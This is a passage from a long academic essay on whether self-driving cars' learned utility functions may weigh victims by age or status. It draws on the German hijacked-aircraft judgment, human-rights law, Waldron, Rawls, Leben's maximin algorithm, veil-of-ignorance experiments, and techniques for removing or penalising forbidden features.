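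The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared void a provision that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane to save others. The Basic Law lets parliament limit the right to life by statute, but the Court held that no statute may violate human dignity, which forbids the state to treat a person as a "mere object". Passengers and crew on a hijacked plane cannot escape and have done nothing to cause the danger. If the state kills them to save others, it denies them the value that every human being has.

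The Court rejected five arguments for the provision:

- Passengers consent to the risk when they board. The Court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- The passengers are doomed anyway. The Court replied that life has the same protection however long it will last. It added that officials would rarely know that nobody on board could survive.
- The passengers have become part of the weapon. According to the Court, this treats people as part of a thing.
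- Citizens must sacrifice themselves for the community. The Court left open whether such a duty could exist when the state itself is under threat, because the Act dealt with lesser emergencies.
- The state must protect people on the ground. The Court accepted this duty but held that the state may fulfil it only by constitutional means.

The Court found that shooting down a plane carrying only attackers would not violate their dignity, because they would be facing the consequences of their own choices. But it struck down the provision even for such planes, because it also held that parliament had no power to authorise the use of military weapons in disaster relief. The provision would therefore have been struck down even without the argument from dignity. Most German scholars of criminal law nonetheless treat that argument as decisive when they ask whether anyone may kill one person to save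 several.

The Court's claim that the passengers die "as a means to save others" is open to dispute. A surgeon who kills a patient for organs needs the patient's body, but the air force doesn't need the passengers, because the shot would stop the plane just as well if they weren't there. On a narrower definition of using someone, their deaths are a side effect. The Court argues more convincingly that the passengers are also entitled to the state's protection, which the statute withdrew when they were helpless.

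For learned utility functions, the most useful part of the judgment is the principle that everyone has dignity, regardless of their characteristics, accomplishments, social status, or physical and mental state. A German statute that ordered cars to weigh status or fitness would conflict directly with this principle, and one that ranked people by their remaining years would conflict with the Court's answer to the claim that the passengers were doomed. Even a majority large enough to amend the constitution could not remove these conflicts, because Article 79(3) of the Basic Law forbids amendments that affect the principle of human dignity.

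### Article 2 and the Moral Machine

Human-rights critics of the Moral Machine reach similar conclusions from international law. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, protects everyone's right to life. It allows the state to use lethal force only to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to suppress a riot. None of these exceptions covers programming cars to kill a particular kind of person. Article 14 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to equal protection of the law.

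The critics conclude that it would be unlawful to program cars to follow the survey results. If one country programmed its cars to hit the old and another programmed them to hit children, each would violate the right to life of the group it chose. They also argue that two people in a car's path have equal chances of survival without such a program, while an age rule reduces one person's chance to zero.

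This argument is strong against weights for status or sex but less conclusive for age, which Article 14 doesn't name. The article's reference to "other status" can cover age, but the European Court of Human Rights accepts unequal treatment that has an objective and reasonable justification. The claim about equal chances is also too simple. A car without an age rule would follow another rule, such as braking and staying in its lane, and whoever stood in that lane would face most of the risk. Still, a rule based on position doesn't single anyone out in advance because of who they are.

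The critics would apply the Convention to any program that prefers one group's survival to another's. But when that preference is based on the number of lives, another lawyer could use Article 2 to reach the opposite conclusion. The European Court has held that states must take reasonable precautions against known dangers to life, including those on the road. A state that forbids cars from favouring the larger group accepts deaths it could have prevented, while a state that requires them to do so shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller group. If the state makes no rule, manufacturers decide. Choosing at random would lead to more deaths over time than saving the larger group. Every policy therefore needs a justification, and on this view the duty to protect life may favour the policy that saves the most people.

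Defenders of this position say the comparison with the hijacked aircraft is misleading. The air force would aim at a plane full of people who would almost certainly die, whereas a car may be able to count the pedestrians on each side but cannot reliably predict who will survive a collision. Like the Ethics Commission in its comparison with vaccination, they add that a rule adopted before anyone knows who will be in the smaller group distributes a shared risk without selecting a victim.

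The European Court's judgment in *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011) gives this argument some support. In 2002 Russian forces pumped gas into a Moscow theatre where armed militants were holding hostages, and many hostages died. The Court held that the decision to use the gas did not breach Article 2, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it, but it did find a breach in the planning of the rescue. The case is only a partial precedent for cars, because the gas was meant to save the same people it endangered, while a pedestrian whom a car hits to save five others gains nothing.

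Anonymity cannot distinguish the car from the plane, because the Aviation Security Act was also a general rule that parliament adopted before anyone knew who would be on a hijacked flight. The people who brought the case were simply frequent flyers. Many people who might be on a hijacked plane one day might be in its target area on another, so they too could have seen the Act as a way to lower their overall risk. The Court still struck it down, because when the order was given the state would be killing particular people who could not escape.

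The better distinction is between reducing risk and turning a vehicle towards someone who will almost certainly die. Most driving decisions are clearly of the first kind. For example, a car may pass a crowded pavement more slowly, or keep further from a group of cyclists even if this brings it slightly nearer to a wall. A defender of strict rights can accept such rules because they improve safety without sacrificing anyone. A car that swerves at a lone bystander on the pavement is much more like the aircraft case. The duty to protect life does not settle it, since the state owes that duty to the bystander too.

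This argument from shared risk does not support a weight for social status. Such a weight would permanently shift danger from executives to homeless people, who would know before any crash that the rule was against them. Age is less clear, because most people who lose from an age rule in old age would have gained from it when they were young. But people who were already old when the cars arrived would face the added risk without ever having had the benefit. On the rights view, then, a ban on using personal characteristics is better supported than a ban on counting lives.

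### Waldron's objection

Lawyers who all take the right to life seriously therefore disagree about what it requires of a car. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron, 2006) starts from this kind of disagreement. Waldron believes in rights and thinks claims about them can be true or false. But people disagree about them in good faith, and a bill of rights usually states them too abstractly to settle the dispute. Somebody has to settle it, and Waldron thinks it should be an elected legislature rather than a court.

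His argument concerns a citizen who loses and asks, "Why them? Why not me?" A legislature can answer that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing its members, who then decided by majority, a procedure that gives every opinion equal weight. A supreme court has a much weaker answer, because its judges don't represent anyone or answer to voters, even if elected politicians appointed them.

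Judges who disagree about a right also take a vote. On the US Supreme Court, five votes defeat four, whatever the quality of the reasons on each side. Waldron finds this hard to defend. Majority voting is fair to citizens because each has a claim to an equal say, but judges have no such claim on their own behalf. Another defence, based on Condorcet's theorem, is that larger groups make fewer mistakes, but that favours a parliament with hundreds of members. Waldron returned to the problem in *Five to Four* (2014), asking why courts settle important questions by "counting heads".

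Waldron also denies that courts discuss rights better than legislatures do. Judges spend much of their time on texts and precedents, while the British members of parliament who debated abortion in 1966 discussed the status of the fetus and the situation of pregnant women. Courts also have a mixed record. Between 1880 and 1935, American courts struck down about 170 labour laws.

If Waldron is right, the hijacked-aircraft judgment looks more like eight judges replacing parliament's view of a right with their own than like a victory for rights. But his argument doesn't help the case for a learned utility function. A citizen who asks "Why them?" has more reason to object to the Moral Machine's visitors than to judges, because nobody elected or appointed the visitors. If legislatures should settle disputes about rights, the German parliament's ban on using personal characteristics prevails over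 the survey.

The best defence of the rights view separates the question of what rights people have from the question of who should have the final say about them, as Waldron himself does. A member of parliament who votes to give executives priority over homeless people may be using a legitimate procedure, but she still wrongs the homeless. Rights can bind legislators in this sense even where courts cannot strike down statutes. The right gives her a reason to vote against the bill and gives voters a reason to remove her if she doesn't.

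A defender of courts can also use Waldron's own conditions. His argument applies only to a society with well-functioning democratic and judicial institutions, where most people care about other people's rights. He admits that a majority can be tyrannical, especially when the people who lose the vote are also the ones whose rights are at stake. A law that ranked pedestrians by status would be an example. Homeless people are a small group, many of whom find it hard to vote, and the law would express other people's low opinion of them. The majority can't expect them to accept that it made an honest mistake about a difficult question. The case for judicial protection is much weaker for a rule about whether to save five people or one, because people disagree about it for respectable reasons and most voters don't know which side of the rule they will be on.

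Dworkin argued more broadly that majority rule has no authority over people the majority does not treat with equal concern. Waldron replies that no political system could require everyone to hold the correct view of everyone else's rights, so it must be enough that people try in good faith to work those rights out. The reply is fair, but people who weigh lives by social status would struggle to meet even that standard.

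Waldron's concession about lifeboats bears directly on the Moral Machine. Dworkin persuaded him that the people in an overcrowded boat should not vote on which of them must go overboard, but Waldron still thinks they may vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws or making the oldest person leave. However, everyone in the boat can see who is oldest, so a vote for the age rule is a vote against that person, while a vote to draw straws is not. A majority can fairly choose a general rule only if the rule does more than describe a victim the voters have already identified. An age rule for cars is better than the lifeboat rule in this respect because most voters will eventually be old, but this defense does not apply to a rule based on social status.

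Bodies other than courts and legislatures could also have the final say on rights. *Rights, Mini-Publics, and Judicial Review* (2022) accepts that Waldron's critique has implications for reform, but disagrees with him about what they are.

### A floor for AI systems

Developers of language models already limit what public preferences can change. In their June 2026 position paper, Kazeev and Phan argue that developers should do this openly. They propose a "non-negotiable floor" that popular opinion cannot override, under which an AI system should aim at competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, the system can adapt to local views on matters such as the balance between growth and conservation, or between the individual and the family.

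Kazeev and Phan support this with surveys of people's beliefs. About 30% of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents say that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. Rejection of homosexuality prevails in countries that together have well over two billion adults. A model that faithfully represented the people it served would have to endorse some of these views, and representing more groups would only add more prejudices.

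These figures are good evidence that aggregation can conflict with rights on a large scale. But the floor protects rights only indirectly. Kazeev and Phan chose its components because each can be tested externally: accuracy against facts, competence against outcomes, honesty against the system's own beliefs, and lawfulness against the predictable application of rules. They think this answers the charge that the floor merely imposes Western values, since none of the tests depends on what a population prefers.

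A status weight is wrong because it denies a person equal concern, and none of these tests measures that. A car could report its status weight honestly, apply it predictably, and use it only where no statute forbids it. Kazeev and Phan say that a commitment against caste segregation should also be non-negotiable, but their four components don't by themselves provide that commitment where the law permits segregation. A right to treatment as an equal would provide it, though people disagree much more about what that right requires than about whether a statement is accurate.

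Waldron's citizen could also ask why a company's engineers should set the floor. Kazeev and Phan reply that a procedure's legitimacy is separate from the quality of the rules it produces, and that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They add that training on human feedback isn't democratic anyway, because it follows whichever annotators a company could afford to hire. They propose that developers publish each version of the floor with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it, though the people who live under the floor would have no vote on it.

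## The case for principles everyone could accept

Some philosophers would test a floor like Kazeev and Phan's by asking whether it could be justified to each person who has to live under it. On this view, a rule for self-driving cars is legitimate only if everyone subject to it, including the person the car will hit, has good reason to accept it.

Majority support doesn't guarantee that a rule can be justified to everyone it affects. If most people would save the executive, that alone gives the homeless pedestrian no reason to accept a rule favoring the executive. Existing law doesn't guarantee it either, since nobody could have justified the Fugitive Slave Act to the people it returned to slavery. Whether a rule is justifiable depends on the reasons people have to accept it, not on how they react. An older man might angrily reject a justifiable rule, or put up with an unjustifiable one out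 of habit.

### Two ideas from Rawls

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it. He called this imaginary situation the original position, and the lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance. According to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, people behind the veil don't know their own or others' social status, race, gender, assets, abilities or education. They can't tailor the principles to their own advantage, so Rawls regarded whatever they would choose as fair.

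He argued that they would choose two principles, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes. The first gives everyone an equal right to the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. This last condition, the difference principle, applies maximin to society by selecting the arrangement whose worst-off members fare best.

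In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked when a state may enforce its rules on citizens who will never agree about religion or morality. His liberal principle of legitimacy holds that political power is proper only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, can reasonably be expected to endorse. These citizens know their age, income and faith, unlike people behind the veil of ignorance. Rawls counts them as reasonable if they offer one another fair terms, keep to those terms when others do, and accept that sincere people can reach different convictions.

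The original position is a method for working out what justice requires, while the principle of legitimacy is a test of whether a state may use its power. A person can reject the veil of ignorance and still accept the principle of legitimacy. A carmaker that correctly worked out what people would choose behind the veil would still have no constitutional power to impose the result.

### Public reasons for self-driving cars

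In *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, Brändle and Schmidt (2021) apply Rawls's later work to self-driving cars. These cars put life and bodily integrity at risk, so a liberal democracy has to regulate them, and regulation that touches fundamental rights must be legitimate. But citizens of a free society hold incompatible religions, philosophies and worldviews, which Rawls called comprehensive doctrines. A state that based its crash rules on just one of these doctrines could not justify those rules to citizens who don't share it.

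Brändle and Schmidt would start instead from the "overlapping consensus", the commitments that all reasonable doctrines share, each for its own reasons. For example, a follower of Immanuel Kant may support a ban on treating people as objects because they believe doing so is always wrong, while a utilitarian may support the same ban because it raises total welfare in the long run.

Brändle and Schmidt use a method called full reflective equilibrium to get from shared commitments to a crash rule. Researchers first find out, partly through empirical work, which relevant commitments citizens share. They then look for conflicts, such as one between a right to mobility and the belief that nobody may impose serious health risks on others. They can revise any commitment to resolve a conflict, and they choose the most plausible overall system. A crash rule is justified if it belongs to that system.

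Two arguments favour this method over a simple compromise. People have their own reasons to keep a rule that fits their convictions about justice, whereas a compromise lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. The method also respects citizens' political autonomy, because they live under rules they would endorse if they reflected on their own beliefs. Brändle and Schmidt concede that neither argument will persuade someone who already holds another theory of legitimacy.

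They treat the Moral Machine as a source of "limited data" about the consensus and warn that a majority of its respondents is not sufficient legitimation. The law is another source, since it records values a society has already agreed on.

On this view, a preference contributes nothing to the justification of a rule if its holders can offer no public reason for it, even if millions of people share it. Suppose a respondent who spares an executive over a homeless pedestrian says that executives simply matter more. The pedestrian has no reason to accept that. If the respondent says instead that executives contribute more to the economy, others can at least assess that reason, but it conflicts with the commitment to equal worth in most liberal constitutions and would probably be rejected.

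The preference for sparing the young may or may not rest on a public reason. One person may spare the child because children are free of sin, which is a poor reason to give a nonbeliever. Another may think that everyone should have the chance to reach old age, which people of many faiths could accept, or at least weigh against equal treatment. Both click on the same picture, so their choices don't reveal their reasons, and the designer would have to look elsewhere for a public reason to give youth any weight. This filter also differs from Dworkin's, which would exclude preferences because they concern how other people fare. But many such preferences, including the wish to save more lives, have good public reasons behind them.

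How much the consensus can settle depends on how much people share. Where they share little, Brändle and Schmidt suggest holding cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers. They consider this a stopgap, partly because traffic law relies on human abilities that are hard to code, such as anticipating what other drivers will do. They also accept that citizens might share a value that rules the cars out, or that engineers might be unable to verify that a machine-learning system follows the values its society agreed on. The verification problem applies directly to a car whose moral behaviour comes from training data.

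Germany seems to have a substantial consensus for banning the use of personal characteristics but little consensus on whether to save the greater number, the question that divided its Ethics Commission. Public reason therefore supports the ban more firmly than it supports any rule about numbers.

### Leben's collision algorithm

Brändle and Schmidt set the original position aside because they think a state may rely on it only where citizens already share a commitment to it. The philosopher Derek Leben builds on it directly in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). He asks which action a self-interested person would agree to from a fair bargaining position, and adopts Rawls's assumption that such a person would use maximin.

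In *Ethics for Robots* (2019), Leben argues against basing a machine's ethics on the public's moral judgements. He points out that many societies have raised people to approve of slavery and torture, and that a machine trained on human judgements will absorb human biases. He thinks morality developed to solve problems of cooperation among self-interested creatures, so engineers should work on those problems rather than imitate our intuitions about them.

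His algorithm has four steps:

1. For each action the car could take, estimate every person's chance of survival.
2. Find the lowest chance under each action.
3. Choose the action whose lowest chance is highest.
4. If actions tie, compare the next-lowest chances, and so on upwards. If they tie all the way, choose at random.

In symbols, the car chooses the action *a* with the largest value of minᵢ pᵢ(a), where pᵢ(a) is person i's chance of survival.

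*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through a case in which four pedestrians stumble into the road. If the car brakes in its lane, each pedestrian has a 0.05 chance of survival and the car's only passenger has a 0.99 chance. If it swerves into a wall, each pedestrian has a 0.99 chance and the passenger has a 0.01 chance. The algorithm chooses the action that gives the worst-off person the better chance, so the car stays in its lane and hits the pedestrians, although swerving would raise the expected number of survivors from 1.19 to 3.97. If the passenger's chance in a crash were 0.05 and the pedestrians' 0.01, the car would swerve. The choice therefore depends on a difference of four percentage points, which is less than the likely error in any such estimate.

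The algorithm also favours whoever is most fragile. A passenger without a seat belt is less likely to survive hitting the wall, which counts in favour of protecting that passenger. Leben replies that dilemmas are too rare for this to make anyone careless. Frailty is a harder problem. If an older man is less likely than a child to survive the same impact, and everything else is equal, maximin sends the car towards the child. That reverses the public's preference, and German regulators might see it as indirect weighting by age. Leben is also willing to let designers include people's remaining years of healthy life, which would make age an explicit factor.

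### One chance in a hundred

An invented case with five people shows what is at stake in the choice of maximin.

| | Person 1 | Each of the other four | Lowest chance | Average chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 3.90 |
| Action B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

Leben's algorithm picks B. Person 1 gains one chance in a hundred of surviving, and each of the others loses 84.

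The case helps to explain why Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects the rule. One objection is that it gives far too much weight to whoever has the lowest chance. If a million people were added to the case, each with a 0.95 chance under A and 0.11 under B, the algorithm would still pick B because of Person 1. Another objection appeals to the Archimedean property, a close relative of the continuity axiom. If one prospect is excellent, another poor and a third slightly worse than poor, a rational person should give up the poor prospect for a gamble that almost always yields the excellent one and carries some tiny risk of the worst. Maximin never allows this.

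Keeling also notes that any rational person wants survival, whereas a chance of survival is only a gamble on it. If the car knew who would live and who would die under each action, Leben's tie-breaking step would make it save the greater number. The worst-off person would die either way, so the car would compare the next worst-off, and so on, until one action had a survivor where the other had a death. Assuming that each person's survival is independent of the others', A leaves more people alive than B over 99% of the time. The rule therefore picks B when applied to chances, even though it would almost always reject B if applied to outcomes.

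The economist John Harsanyi accepted the veil but not maximin. In his 1975 essay *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, he imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, which might crash. Under maximin, only the worst outcome counts, so the New Yorker should stay, however safe flying is. Harsanyi proposed that a person behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the rule with the best average prospects. In the case above, A gives that person a 0.78 chance of survival instead of 0.11, so the car takes A.

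Harsanyi's rule does not support averaging Moral Machine weights, because it averages how well the affected people would fare, whereas the Moral Machine collects onlookers' views about who should live. If survival is what counts, a person behind either Harsanyi's or Rawls's veil has no reason to give an executive extra weight. Such a person could disagree with German law on age, however. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) note in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* that a utilitarian principle favours younger patients for ventilators because this should save more years of life.

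Among other answers, a defender of Leben could repeat his point that any moral rule gives counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. That is true, but the same point would excuse almost any rule.

Rawlsians also deny that people behind the veil may assume an equal chance of being anyone, an assumption Harsanyi needs to calculate an average. But in this case the odds hardly matter, because B offers the better prospect only to someone who is more than 98.8% sure of being Person 1. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls to the continuity axiom. He thinks a Rawlsian's most natural reply is to reject the axiom, but argues that this fails to rescue the difference principle. Rejecting continuity makes sense for someone who won't risk slavery for a higher income, but it is hard to see why anyone would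 reject it over the difference between a 10% and an 11% chance of living.

A more promising answer is to treat small differences as ties. A car can't estimate survival to the nearest percentage point, so it could count 0.10 and 0.11 as equal and compare the next-lowest chances, which favour A. Somebody would then have to choose the margin. Such ties also aren't transitive. With a margin of 0.015, 0.10 ties with 0.11 and 0.11 ties with 0.12, but 0.10 counts as lower than 0.12.

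Designers could instead give extra weight to the worst-off without giving them absolute priority. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* discusses one such view, the philosopher Lara Buchak's "Weight-Ranked Utilitarianism", which weights people's interests by their position in a distribution. A weighted rule would select A here unless it gave Person 1's chance more than 336 times the weight of each other person's chance. A designer can also combine utilitarian and Rawlsian objectives in one function.

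Rawls might well have rejected the algorithm. He meant maximin to apply to the basic structure of society, under conditions that include a guaranteed minimum people can live with, and an 11% chance of survival is far from such a minimum.

The failure of maximin does not refute the basic idea that actions should be justifiable to each person. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject each principle that would permit it, which suggests comparing each person's complaint. Person 1 can complain of losing one chance in a hundred under A, while each of the others can complain of losing 84 under B. On that comparison, the car's designers could not justify B.

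Survival chances also leave out the difference between killing and letting die, which matters to rights. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A car can brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but saving the crowd. Keeling thinks the car may brake, because killing differs from letting die. Leben's algorithm makes the car ram the motorcyclist if the motorcyclist would survive if the car braked. A procedure named after Rawls can therefore require the kind of killing that the German court condemned in its judgment on hijacked aircraft.

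### What people choose behind a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi made predictions that researchers can test, at least roughly. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of unequal density, and earned more money for a larger harvest. Each chose whether the group's AI assistant should collect as many trees as possible, which favoured the rich fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, while others chose from behind a veil of ignorance.

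Each odds ratio below is the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged with the veil, divided by the odds without it. For example, if 50% chose to help without the veil, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% did so with it.

| Study | Recruited | Version | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic game | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Live game with avatars | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) |
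| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | The principles were labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

The researchers then moved each participant to a random field and asked for a new choice. In study 2, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now had a selfish reason to switch. Among them, 66% of those in the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. Mentioning fairness also predicted participants' choices behind the veil far better than their attitude to risk did. But participants explained their choices afterwards, so some may have used fairness to defend a choice they had made for another reason.

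The two large studies are good evidence of a moderate effect in this game. The ratio in the first study is much larger, but its interval is very wide. Study 5 suggests that the effect depends on describing the principles in words, and the phrase "most disadvantaged" invites sympathy. The stakes were also small, with a harvesting bonus of at most £1.50.

No independent team appears to have repeated the tree game, and experiments about cars point the other way. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) found that people who first reasoned behind a veil made more utilitarian choices, including on policy for self-driving cars. In the car task, participants imagined having a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger and nine-in-ten of being a pedestrian, so even a selfish person would want to save the pedestrians. Later researchers gave people even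 odds of being anyone and still found more utilitarian choices.

In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) offered maximin as a separate option. They gave 239 Italians three possible manoeuvres for a car carrying one passenger towards three pedestrians. Participants first saw only the four chances of survival, then saw which chance belonged to which role, without knowing which role was theirs.

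| Manoeuvre | Passenger, then three pedestrians | Chose it, roles hidden | Chose it, roles shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 99%, 1%, 1%, 99% | 4% | 6% |
| Save the most people | 1%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 64% | 52% |
| Maximin | 42%, 38%, 38%, 90% | 33% | 42% |

Maximin had a much stronger case here than in the invented example, since it raised the lowest chance from 1% to 38%. Yet when participants knew least, most still preferred to save more lives, contrary to what Bruno and colleagues had predicted from Rawls. Participants later shifted towards maximin, but this may partly reflect the order of the scenarios, which was the same for everyone. Once they learned their own role, 72% of the pedestrians but 28% of the passengers chose to save the most people.

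An older experiment suggests why the results differ. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes how Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked 34 groups of five students to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income. The students could choose maximin, the highest average, the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, or the highest average with a cap on inequality. According to Weidinger and colleagues, Frohlich's experiments found support for principles that combined a guaranteed minimum with maximisation. The tree game did not offer that option, which some of the people who chose to help the disadvantaged might have preferred.

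*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* reran the students' experiment with AI agents in place of people. The agents' judgements could differ from the students' and varied with the model and the language used. A developer therefore can't rely on a language model alone to find out what people would agree to.

Greene, Huang and Bazerman take their findings in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* as further support for judging actions by their consequences. The findings count against Leben's assumption that self-interested people behind a veil would use maximin. They are weaker evidence about what is right. A third of Bruno's participants chose maximin, and being outvoted, even behind a veil, doesn't give them a reason to accept the other rule.

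### Norms negotiated for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a form of agreement that does not require a veil of ignorance. They argue that an AI system should follow normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate and agree on those standards. They offer this as an alternative to aligning a system with the preferences of its user, its developer or humanity as a whole.

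People who disagree about ethics often agree on what a role requires. A Catholic and an atheist with opposite views on euthanasia may both expect a pharmacist to give accurate advice, keep confidences and treat customers without favouritism. People who would answer the Moral Machine's dilemmas differently may all expect a driver to brake early, keep to the lane and stay off the pavement. Standards based on roles can also differ from one system to another, so nobody has to find a single function that ranks every outcome for every machine.

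A status weight would be hard to get through such a negotiation if homeless people took part, because they would have no reason to accept it. But the outcome depends on who takes part and what happens if talks fail. A carmaker can wait, while pedestrians who refuse its terms may meet its cars on the road anyway. An agreement reached under those conditions may only reflect who had more power, which is the sort of compromise Brändle and Schmidt distrust. Existing roles are not a safe starting point either, since societies have often expected servants and wives to obey. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore need a standard of fair negotiation, and justifying that standard raises the original question again.

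### Agreement that nobody gave

The oldest objection to the original position is that nobody was ever in it. Dworkin argued in 1973 that a hypothetical contract has no binding force of its own. If a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learned on Tuesday that it was a masterpiece, no court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, an older man in the road might have agreed to a rule that spares the young if he hadn't known his age, but he does know it and never agreed. The German court likewise refused to treat boarding a plane as consent to being shot down.

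Rawlsians can answer that they never treated hypothetical agreement as a kind of consent. The veil is meant to show which reasons remain once nobody can argue from self-interest, and those reasons apply to the older man whether or not he agreed. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument only as strong as the reasons, and somebody has to judge them. Leben and Harsanyi started from much the same imaginary bargain but reached opposite rules, because they made different assumptions about what the people in it would know and how they would treat risk.

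Public reason has the same difficulty with the word "reasonable". If everyone counts as reasonable, one stubborn citizen can veto any rule. If only people who accept equal worth count, the status preference fails partly because the theorist's definition excludes the people who hold it. That definition is easy to defend against someone who thinks homeless people matter less, but it helps much less with whether to kill one person to save five, because people who fully accept equal worth disagree about that.

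Brändle and Schmidt acknowledge that anyone can be mistaken about what citizens share and how much weight they give it, and they call for empirical research. Research can correct some errors, but it doesn't give researchers the authority to decide. A carmaker that announced what all reasonable people would accept would have no more authority over the older man than one that fitted its weights to a survey. A parliament, or a body of citizens who had actually deliberated together, would have a better claim to apply the test, but that claim would rest on how it was chosen and how it reached its decision. The people it failed to persuade could still say it had judged the reasons wrongly.

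## Building rights and justice into a learned model

Whoever has the authority to decide how a self-driving car must treat the people around it, engineers still have to implement that decision in software. If the car uses a learned utility function, they can do so by changing the features the function receives, the objective the car optimizes, the actions the car can take, or the answers the function learns from.

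### Deleting forbidden features

The most direct way to obey Germany's ban on weighing personal characteristics is to remove them from the function. A designer can split the weighted sum into lawful features and personal characteristics, and multiply the personal part by a factor s:

u(x) = (sum of wᵢfᵢ(x) over lawful features) + s × (sum of wᵢfᵢ(x) over personal characteristics)

At s = 1, this is the function that the public's answers produced. At s = 0, personal characteristics no longer count.

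The three voters' averaged weights were 1.0 for each life, 1.5 for being a child and −0.2 for being old. With the age weights counted in full (s = 1), one child scores 2.5 and two old people together score 1.6, so the car saves the child. With the age weights removed (s = 0), the child scores 1.0 and the two old people score 2.0, so the car saves the old people, although two of the three voters would have saved the child.

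The car now obeys the ban, but it chooses whom to hit based only on the number of lives. On the strict reading of human dignity, the German constitution forbids that comparison too. If the designer also removes the number of lives from the model, both options score zero, and the car needs a tie-breaker, such as staying on course.

Deletion can also remove too much. Without its twenty counts of character types, the 2017 voting-based system could not distinguish a person from a dog, so it could not give human life the priority that the German statute requires. The designer would instead have to merge the counts into one for people and one for animals.

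Features that act as proxies for the deleted ones are a harder problem. Suppose the designer deletes age before fitting the weights but keeps a feature for being under 140 centimetres tall. Respondents who saved children were usually saving someone short, so the fitting procedure gives shortness much of the weight that childhood would have had. If that weight is 1.2, the child scores 2.2 against 2.0 for the two old people, and the car saves the child again even though the function has no term for age.

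In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) make the same point with an imaginary coffee machine that decides for itself whom to serve. Its owners discover that it serves young men but never old women. The machine has no notion of age or sex, but people can still recognise its behaviour as discrimination.

It is safer to fit the weights with age included and set the age weights to zero afterwards. The fitting procedure can then attribute the effect of age to age, and less of it to height. This requires the designer to collect data that the car is not allowed to use. It also works only for models with separate weights, and a neural network has no single weight for age.

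A regulator could instead test the finished car by replacing a child in a simulated scene with an old man and checking whether the car's choice changes. The regulator would have to decide whether to change the pedestrian's height and walking speed as well. Keeping them the same would miss a car that uses them as proxies for age, but changing them may give the car a lawful reason to behave differently, because it needs to predict where each pedestrian will go. A car that could not recognise children might also fail to slow down for one who is about to run into the road. The designer therefore has to keep age out of the choice between victims while letting other parts of the system use it.

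### Adding fairness to the objective

A designer can also leave the forbidden features in place and penalise their use. In one version, the fitting procedure maximises

(fit to people's answers) − λ × (sum of the squared weights on personal characteristics)

A larger λ makes those weights smaller. If it multiplies both age weights by the same factor s, the child scores 1.0 + 1.5s and the two old people score 2.0 − 0.4s. The choice reverses only when s falls below about 0.53. At s = 0.6, the child still scores higher, 1.90 to 1.76.

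With one child and one old man, the scores are 1.0 + 1.5s and 1.0 − 0.2s, so the child scores higher for every s above zero. Shrinking the weights therefore never produces compliance in the case where public preference conflicts most plainly with the statute. A soft penalty can make violations rarer, but it does not guarantee that the car obeys the law.

Penalties on actions have a similar weakness. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) considers an agent that can push one person off a bridge to save several others from drowning. If the agent learns from rewards, its decision depends on whether the penalty for pushing outweighs the reward for the rescue. If the penalty is 10 points and the reward is 3 points per person saved, the agent will push to save four people but not three.

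A penalty on outcomes also cannot express a ban on acting for a particular reason. It can be lawful for a car to brake in its lane and still hit an old man standing there, but it is unlawful for the car to steer towards him because he is old. The victim and the injury may be identical in both cases, so a penalty that depends only on the outcome would be the same.

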